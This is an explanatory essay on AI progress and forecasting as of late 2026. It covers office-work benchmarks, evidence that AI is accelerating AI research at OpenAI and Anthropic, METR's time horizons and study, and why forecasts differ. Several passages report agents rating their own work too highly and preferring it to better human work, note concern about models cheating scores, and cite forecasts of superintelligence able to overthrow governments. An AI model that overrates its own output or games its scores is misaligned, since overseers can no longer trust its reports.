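Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six newer models given the test in November met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The index therefore did not reflect a large difference in performance on office work. Two Claude models did match a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and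 had trouble picking out the main finding. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

The result "none on any task" understates what the models can do, for two reasons. First, a task counts as done only if the model meets every requirement. A model that met each of ten independent requirements 82% of the time would meet all ten about 14% of the time, and at 95% it would do so 60% of the time. Second, the researchers remove tasks that AI can do, so models will keep failing the test until very late. Hong and colleagues, for example, removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that job.

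Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, published in February, describes an earlier trial in which a staff researcher tried AI on several of his own tasks. The AI failed them all. One was copying an article from Google Docs to two websites, but the agent got stuck on the footnotes. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of managing the whole job by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

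### Missing ability or missing practice

Many of these failures seem to come from a lack of practice. Drones learned to race once their simulator was accurate, and π0.5 could tidy homes it had never seen once it had data from enough different ones. In freelance work, the kind of task predicted failure better than its length did. Developers have spent billions on coding, but few have much reason to build a practice environment for transcribing music. On this view, the abilities that sceptics find missing are ones nobody has yet trained for, and there are fewer of them each year.

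This explanation accounts less well for agents' poor judgement of their own work, which turned up in both tests of office work. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their output, so it added a critic. Epoch AI found that they preferred their own output to better work. GPT-6 Astra's misread experiment shows the same fault. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by which he means as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He says its gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. Poor judgement of one's own work would be a gap of that kind.

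Models lack good judgement, which also causes the shortage of practice. A report or an animation has to be marked by a person, who is slow and expensive, or by another model, which misses the same faults. So practice in judged work can't grow as it did in mathematics until models are better judges. They may already be improving at this, since Anthropic's best score on the freelance projects rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in a few months. It isn't clear how much of that rise carried over from mathematics and code, because companies don't publish everything they train on and may have practised on similar office work directly. Either way, progress on computer work has been too fast to give much support to a wait of decades. The robot results support that wait better, though not strongly.

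Laboratory experiments can also check a model's work against the real world. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their targets when scientists made and tested them. A success rate of about one in nine is useful when a laboratory can test hundreds of designs together, but it would be of little use in bridge building, where engineers can't build and test hundreds of designs to find the ones that work.

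## Whether AI is now speeding up AI research

A program can grade only some of the work in AI research. It can measure a new model's prediction error in minutes, but somebody has to decide which of a hundred possible experiments deserves a week on the company's chips. Step 4 of the argument for urgency depends on how much of the work AI can take over and how much that speeds up research. Until 2026 people mostly argued about this by analogy. Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on their own research, and Anthropic has let outsiders in to check.

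### Patel's argument from mathematics

Models have become very good at settling well-defined mathematical questions, but there is little sign that they can think of good ones. Patel argues that this gap matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a proof is mostly a means to that, so few would care about a machine that settled thousands of random conjectures. An AI lab wants a training method that gets a better model out of the same chips, even if nobody can explain why it works. A machine that tried thousands of small changes to a training run and kept the ones that helped would be very valuable to the lab.

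Patel's example is the transformer, which he discussed with the AI researcher Sholto Douglas. Before the 2017 paper that introduced it, many researchers had studied attention, a method of weighting the earlier words in a text by their relevance to the next one. Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years sooner. If so, the delay came from nobody combining known ideas, a task that should suit a model trained on every paper and able to keep trying combinations.

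The example relies on hindsight, because in 2015 attention was one promising idea among many, and a laboratory would have had to pay to test the others too. Patel's general point about priorities is stronger, since pretraining researchers do have a number they want to lower.

Cindy Wu has since objected that the hard part is finding a score a model can't cheat. In response, Patel also suggests timing how long a model trained only on data from before 1700 would take to work out general relativity. That would be a fair test of originality, but slow for everyday use.

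A reader called Jim, who uses AI at work, wrote that he was seeing nothing like what Patel described. Patel didn't dispute this. He has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive than they could be because they lack basic learning abilities, and he notes that well-scoped coding is a small part of an industry that makes up about 1% of the economy. His claim requires only a model that excels at the narrow job of improving models. Jim's experience is good evidence that AI isn't about to replace most office workers, but it has little bearing on step 4.

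### What agents finish without help

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

A November sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

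A success rate isn't a speed-up, because somebody has to hand over the task, check the result and redo the failures. If a task takes a person T hours, handing over and checking takes c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p, then

speed-up = T / (c + (1 − p)T)

Suppose T is three hours and c is half an hour.

| Tasks at OpenAI | Completed without help | Speed-up in this example |
|---|---|---|
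| Two to four hours long, March | 23% | 1.07 |
| Two to four hours long, October | 46% | 1.4 |
| Monitoring training runs, October | 79% | 2.7 |
| Writing inference code, October | 25% | 1.09 |

In this example, the agents would hardly have been worth using in March, but by October they would have saved nearly a third of the time. The example slightly understates their value, because a failed attempt often contains something useful and a researcher can do other work while several agents run.

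Researchers use coding agents heavily. Patel reports that the heaviest tenth of users at OpenAI went from using about $1,000 worth of agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Udinmwen gives a figure of up to $23,000 a day in November. But these figures don't measure research output. Grendel1209 (2026), a commenter in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, noticed that OpenAI's charts showed the number of experiments per researcher almost levelling off, even though use of coding agents had risen by about 900% since July and lines of code per person had also risen steeply.

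Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against a large speed-up at any company. We would expect this from Erdil's bakery example, because an agent can write the code for ten experiments in an afternoon, but the company still needs chips to run them. Researchers may also be choosing better experiments, which the count wouldn't measure. OpenAI said in September that its overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with such measures.

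Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and models tend to overrate their own work. But this bias was presumably present in February too, so it can't easily explain the rise.

Most of these tasks involve carrying out part of someone else's idea. A harder test of Patel's argument would be to ask models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. He expects models to be good at well-scoped problems like this, where the gain can be measured. Models that fell well short of the human method could still be useful researchers if they found many smaller gains in different places.

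### Time horizons

METR has the best-known measure of how far agents can get alone. Its researchers time human experts on a set of software tasks, run AI agents on the same tasks, and fit a curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent completes 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour ones. The hours measure difficulty, and the agent may need only minutes to do the work. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can replace someone for 12 hours.

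*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, puts the growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending.

The measure is hard to forecast. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

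Measuring it had already become difficult, because METR had too few hard tasks to tell the strongest models apart. It had only 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. As a result, the model's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, but beyond thirty minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the earlier growth in time horizons required less improvement in AI ability than the recent growth on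 long tasks.

Cotra doubts that the idea of a time horizon makes sense for very long tasks. A project of several months may be a collection of shorter tasks, since people can divide it among several workers in a way they can't usefully divide an hour of debugging. If that were entirely true, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work could take on projects of any size by dividing them up. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months.

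METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the researchers added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

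Designing good tests is a large part of AI research, and it is the part Wu had in mind. A model that can raise the score on any test but can't design a good one still needs people to tell it what to work on. Such a model could still speed up AI research, but only part of the work.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on step 4 comes from METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic to analyse the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested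 nor received access to them.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times wouldn't have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

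That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, it got anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later gain, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

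*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR said it could "confidently" rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

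Readers can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic was concerned that the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is sensible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic gives that judgement some weight. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of a staff survey as evidence that AI couldn't yet automate research, because the sample was small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR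 calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models carried little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's team doesn't seem to have set out to find a large speedup either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. So it is fairly safe to believe that Anthropic sped up, but the factor of two is much less reliable.

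### Another explanation for the jump

nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but thinks that AI research assistants may have had little to do with it. On this view, Anthropic's jump in late 2025 is the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had in 2024. If coding agents had added a second speed-up on top of the first, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as they did before 2024, and they aren't. Anthropic had been slightly faster than OpenAI before either change, so its doubled pace is faster too, and this may be how it took the lead.

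This account explains late 2025 well, and METR also thinks other causes mattered then. It explains 2026 less well, because Anthropic's pretraining loss has fallen about twice as fast since April as before. A late start on reinforcement learning wouldn't cause that directly, although better synthetic text from models trained with reinforcement learning might. Anthropic had also been gaining from reinforcement learning well before late 2025, as the early Sonnet models show, though perhaps on a smaller scale.

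Anthropic let METR see the training compute for each kind of training, which should have helped to settle the question. METR still concluded that AI was the main cause by October. But the evidence that persuaded METR is redacted, so others can't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic built a bigger model. Mythos Preview, in April 2026, scored far above its predecessors, and Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with no change of pace afterwards. The unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fit the points quite well. There are too few points to choose between that and METR's steady growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but both include some acceleration that a bigger model doesn't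 explain.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. She took no part in the Anthropic study and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Her reasoning has three stages:

1. Models improve because of more training compute and because of better methods. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve by more than double to double the total. If methods supplied half of the earlier progress, they now have to improve three times as fast.
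2. Better methods require both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the company has no more chips for experiments than it would have had anyway, the rate of discovery grows only as the square root of the work. Going three times as fast takes nine times the work.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas faster, so each new one takes more effort. After several months at the higher pace, Cotra guesses that AI must be multiplying the researchers' work by about ten.

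She imagines every researcher at Anthropic having ten days for each day outside. Polls of the company's staff gave a similar number, about 12, but staff voted by emoji on an internal chat, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

The answer is extremely sensitive to where one starts. Let S be the overall speed-up from AI. If methods supplied half of the earlier progress, the first two stages give

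increase in researchers' work = (2S − 1)²

Putting METR's range of estimates through this formula, before any allowance for harder ideas, gives the following.

| Measured speed-up | If AI caused all of it | If AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 | 3.2 times | 2.7 times |
| 1.9 | 7.8 times | 6.0 times |
| 2.9 | 23 times | 16 times |

The agreement between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 means little, because another equally defensible reading of the benchmarks would have given 3.

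People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took about 20% longer when they used AI, though they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results became unreliable, partly because many programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Their refusal suggests that they find AI useful, but it also means that such trials, the best way to measure the effect, no longer work.

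Other estimates fall in between. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defined a fourfold speed-up as one where a company would be indifferent between having the AI and having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour without it. The post considered it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. That doesn't mean research was eight times faster, but every model Kwa tried gave a speed-up of more than twofold.

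One standard way to do such a calculation is to raise the multiple by which code output has grown to the power of coding's share of research. Eight times the code then gives about 2.8 times the research if coding is half of the work (8^0.5), and twice the research if coding is a third. Kwa assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, which is doubtful when an agent writes it. He also notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

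### If the speed-up compounds

A company that works twice as fast makes ten years of progress in five. Cotra worries that the speedup will keep growing, with each improvement in the models making the next one come sooner.

Count progress in old-pace years, meaning the amount that used to take a year. Suppose that each old-pace year of progress doubles the speed of research. The first takes a year, the second half a year and the third a quarter:

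1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

No matter how many years of progress at the old pace are added, they never take more than two calendar years in total. A company that has already doubled its speed has used up the first of those years, so all the remaining progress would fit into the next twelve months. Cotra's naive extrapolation follows this logic and implies superintelligence within a year.

If AI can't speed up a fifth of the work, such as waiting for a long training run, the rule behind Erdil's argument implies that research can never go more than five times as fast as before.

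| Old-pace years of progress | Calendar years if AI speeds up everything | If it can't speed up 20% | If it can't speed up 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 6.0 |

A fixed bottleneck prevents an explosion, but progress is still very fast. Even with the 20% limit, a decade of progress at the old pace takes less than four years. Bottlenecks imply a wait of several decades only if they cover nearly all of the work, or if human-level AI is many decades away at the old pace.

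Progress would slow more if new ideas became harder to find. If each old-pace year of progress takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, while research speed still doubles, the blocks take 1, 0.75, 0.56 years and so on, and the total approaches four years instead of two. If each takes twice as much work, every block takes a year and progress doesn't accelerate, even though AI is doing more of the research. The extrapolation therefore depends on whether models get better at research faster than research gets harder.

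The results so far don't show such a curve. If Anthropic had doubled its pace in October 2025, and doubled it again after each further year's worth of progress at the old pace, it would have gone through every doubling in the series by October 2026. Instead, a straight line with a steeper slope fits the year reasonably well. That rules out the numbers in the example, but the data are so noisy that slower compounding could easily go undetected. Mowshowitz points out that adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, which might be an early sign of a curve or just noise.

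Cotra explains the straight line by arguing that the human workforce grows at about its old rate while ideas get harder to find, so AI's help must have been increasing all along to keep the pace at two. She may be right, but then most of the extra help has only offset the growing difficulty, and superintelligence within a year requires AI's help to start growing faster than the difficulty does.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw nothing that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR considered a shortage of chips for experiments, which is the obvious candidate given the levelling-off at OpenAI. METR also understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model,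 although researchers described "signs of life". METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so a company could double its progress on those every few months and still have agents that can't design a useful test.

More data should soon help show whether AI is speeding up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, noted on 4 December that Anthropic had reported a score of 186.3 on its index for an unreleased model, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. A commenter replied that this was on trend, since the pace between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 would have led to about 185 by mid-November. At the recent rate of about 29 points a year, Anthropic's best model would score about 208 in August 2027. If the speed of research instead doubled with each 29 points gained from here, the model would score about 217, and the gap would widen quickly after that.

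## Why informed observers give different dates

Forecasts from late 2026 run from 2027 to 2040, and some surveys of AI researchers give dates in the next century. The table below lists several of these dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave his forecast in the November debate with Erdil that Patel hosted. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), gives the group's joint forecast. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, gave his forecast on Patel's podcast, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The survey dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The panel's figure comes from *Introducing LEAP*, and the markets' range comes from *Artificial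 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after AI research speeds itself up | over 50% | before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | the same | about 20% | before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | full automation | 50% | 2040 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if development doesn't slow | about 33% | within a year |
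| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | expects it, gives no figure | by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would rather have them than the best human team | over 50% | before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% | before 2028 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% | 2047 |
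| AI researchers, October 2023 | machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% | 2116 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | a "rapid progress" scenario | 23% | by 2030 |
| Prediction markets, early 2026 | AGI, with varying definitions | central estimate | 2030s |

### Forecasts of different events

Informed observers give different dates partly because they are timing different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six possibilities, including the moment AI takes over AI research, the moment human decisions stop mattering, and the moment everyone is dead. Erdil's two forecasts are compatible because they also concern different events. He gives about a 20% chance of a sudden explosion before 2029, while his median of 2040 is for full automation by any route, including slow ones.

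Forecasters also give different dates because they assume different conditions. Christiano and the AI Futures Project both assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and considers a slowdown as likely as not. Their overall forecast is 35%, even though they agree entirely with a colleague who assumes no slowdown and quotes 60%.

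A forecaster's most likely year can also differ from their median, the year by which they think the chance reaches 50%. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and many readers took that year to be the group's median. The group later added a note that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its medians were somewhat later. For example, if the chance of arrival is 5% in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later decades, 2027 is the most likely year, but the total doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2029.

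### Two survey questions that sound alike

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the best-known survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Her team asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. These are the years by which the combined answers reached 50%:

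| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for automating every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but in the 2023 survey by Grace's team it was 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the gap to the occupation question requiring economic deployment as well as ability. That can't be right, because the team told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

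A more likely cause is what the respondents had just been thinking about. Those asked about all occupations had first given dates for particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one that they expected machines to master among the last. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has pictured "tasks" in general. Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the wording can move the answer by 69 years, neither date is a very reliable measure of what researchers know.

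People also tend to give later dates when a question names a year and asks for a probability than when it names a probability and asks for a year. Analysts then have to turn each person's few answers into a curve and combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance within 20 years and a 40% chance within 50, and says nothing about later years. Analysts who assume that the yearly risk stays at its average for years 20 to 50 will calculate that the total chance reaches 50% after 69 years, while those who assume that it halves after year 50 will get 88 years.

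None of this means the respondents were unrepresentative. The 2023 survey received answers from 2,778 researchers, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is some evidence that enthusiasts weren't overrepresented.

The trend between surveys is probably more informative than any one date, because the wording stayed much the same. The 2023 respondents put the date when machines could do every task 13 years earlier than the 2022 respondents had, after a single year that included the launch of ChatGPT. Surveys with different wording are harder to compare. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 from a poll conducted several years earlier. That is close to the 2023 result, but the question covered only machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person. By 2023, researchers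 had therefore come to expect something much harder by about the same date.

The 2047 figure also reflects what experts thought in 2023. In February 2026, PYMNTS cited the study behind it as dating from October 2025, but that study is the journal version of the 2023 survey, whose respondents answered before anyone had released a reasoning model.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, surveys the same specialists repeatedly, which should avoid that problem. Its organisers reported that the average expert gave a 28% chance to a slow scenario by 2030 and 23% to a "rapid" one, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, develops new cancer cures and outcompetes any human software engineer. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* objected that this summary misreported the answers, because the question asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.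 A panellist who was certain of moderate progress but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid should have answered 25% for the rapid scenario. The objection seems correct, so the 23% is only a rough guide to how likely the panel thinks that scenario is.

### Trends and past technologies

Even forecasters who are dating the same precisely defined event have to decide what AI progress resembles. The AI Futures Project mostly extends trends in AI itself, an approach that expects the trends to continue unless there is evidence they will stop. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. Someone who starts from that comparison needs a lot of evidence before accepting a date like 2027.

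Trend forecasts look more objective than they are. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used a simple one to estimate when AI would become an "automated coder". They defined this as AI for which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If AI makes coders u times as fast today, and the company reaches the milestone at a speed-up of U, then

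months to wait = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

D is the number of months the extra speed, u − 1, takes to double. Kokotajlo's best guesses were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for D. Each row below changes one of these guesses.

| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's best guesses | 21 | May 2028 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
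| Coders are already 4 times as fast | 13 | September 2027 |
| Coders are only 1.04 times as fast | 44 | April 2030 |

The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound of 1.04 is based on the larger trial with programmers that METR later judged unreliable. Both figures come from evidence about programmers, but they imply dates two and a half years apart.

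The three authors also built a fuller model together and discussed its evidence for months. They still disagreed about when the automated coder would arrive:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

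Informed observers nearly agree about how early advanced AI could arrive. They disagree mainly about how long it could take if the current trend doesn't continue, which can't be estimated from the trend itself. Eli Lifland, a leading member of the *AI 2027* team, leaves a 10% chance that it will take more than 44 years, so even he gives some weight to the decades-long wait that Brooks or Narayanan might expect.

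In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because METR's time horizons had grown faster. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon such a coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new estimate of one doubling every four months, that change alone brought the date forward by about six months. It was a reasonable response to using a better model, but it reflected a new opinion about what the coder requires rather than measured progress towards it.

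The outside view, which relies on how similar things have usually turned out, may partly explain another gap between forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting specialists gave a median of 20%, while superforecasters, generalists with excellent records of predicting world events, gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they considered a future in which AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. They therefore partly doubted that such AI would exist, but even with it they thought a speed-up that large was unlikely. It would be a threefold speed-up, compared with METR's estimate of about twofold for Anthropic on well-specified tasks.

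### What counts as evidence

Patel changed his mind within about three months. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, and the change came largely from watching AI solve mathematical problems. Erdil saw the same results and moved much less. Both can be reasoning correctly, because evidence changes a forecast only to the extent that one hypothesis predicted it better than the other:

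new odds = old odds × P(evidence if AI is near) / P(evidence if AI is far)

Someone who starts with a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2029 (odds of 1 to 4) would move to even odds if they thought the new mathematics was four times as likely if superintelligence is near than if it isn't. If, like Erdil, they expected machines to overtake people at mathematics long before most other work, they would think the proofs were nearly as likely either way. A ratio of 1.2 would raise their 20% only to 23%. Most of the argument about checkable tasks is about the size of this ratio. Patel thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that machines are good at, so he can justify a higher ratio than someone who thinks AI research depends on taste.

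Information from inside the laboratories may also explain why the dates differ. The AI Futures Project's November forecast depended more on METR's report from inside Anthropic than on any other source. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on that measure. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. He had seen a 50% chance of the superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029, and afterwards everyone in the group thought it likely in 2027.

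Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that one METR report shouldn't change anyone's forecast so much if they already believed what the companies were publishing, and asks what people had expected METR to find. He puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people who reacted too little before are now overreacting. His criticism of the timing is fair, but an outside check on a company's claims has some value even if it confirms them.

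Access to a laboratory doesn't determine a person's timeline. Erdil works at Google DeepMind and Kokotajlo no longer works at any AI company, yet Kokotajlo has the shorter timeline. Larger samples suggest that a person's employer explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. In March, Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) compared academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and 2.5% annual growth in the American economy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) likewise reports no systematic difference between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy, though the panel as a whole expected much less progress than the leaders of AI companies did.

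### Incentives and borrowed opinions

Company leaders raise money by promising rapid progress, safety organisations get more attention if the danger seems near, and well-known sceptics have reputations to protect. People also choose where to work partly because of what they believe. Someone who expects nothing important from AI is unlikely to join Anthropic, so a company can be full of people who expect advanced AI soon even if working there changed nobody's mind.

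It is hard to correct forecasts for the forecasters' suspected biases. In 2020 Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a large study that gave a median of about 2050 for AI that would transform the world. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten had suspected that such forecasts were too early because people hoped to live to see AGI, but later decided that bias had made them too late. Another commenter in the same discussion said that guessing at people's motives instead of checking their track records was easy to justify but actively misleading.

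Copying is easier to study because honest forecasters admit to it, as Arnold did in 2018 and Kokotajlo did in August 2026. The staff surveys implied that the extra speed from coding AI doubled about every 3.6 months, but Kokotajlo used 5 months because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, whose judgement he respects, thought it was slower. Deferring to these friends made his date for the automated coder six months later in the simple formula, whereas people often suspect that a small community talks itself into early dates.

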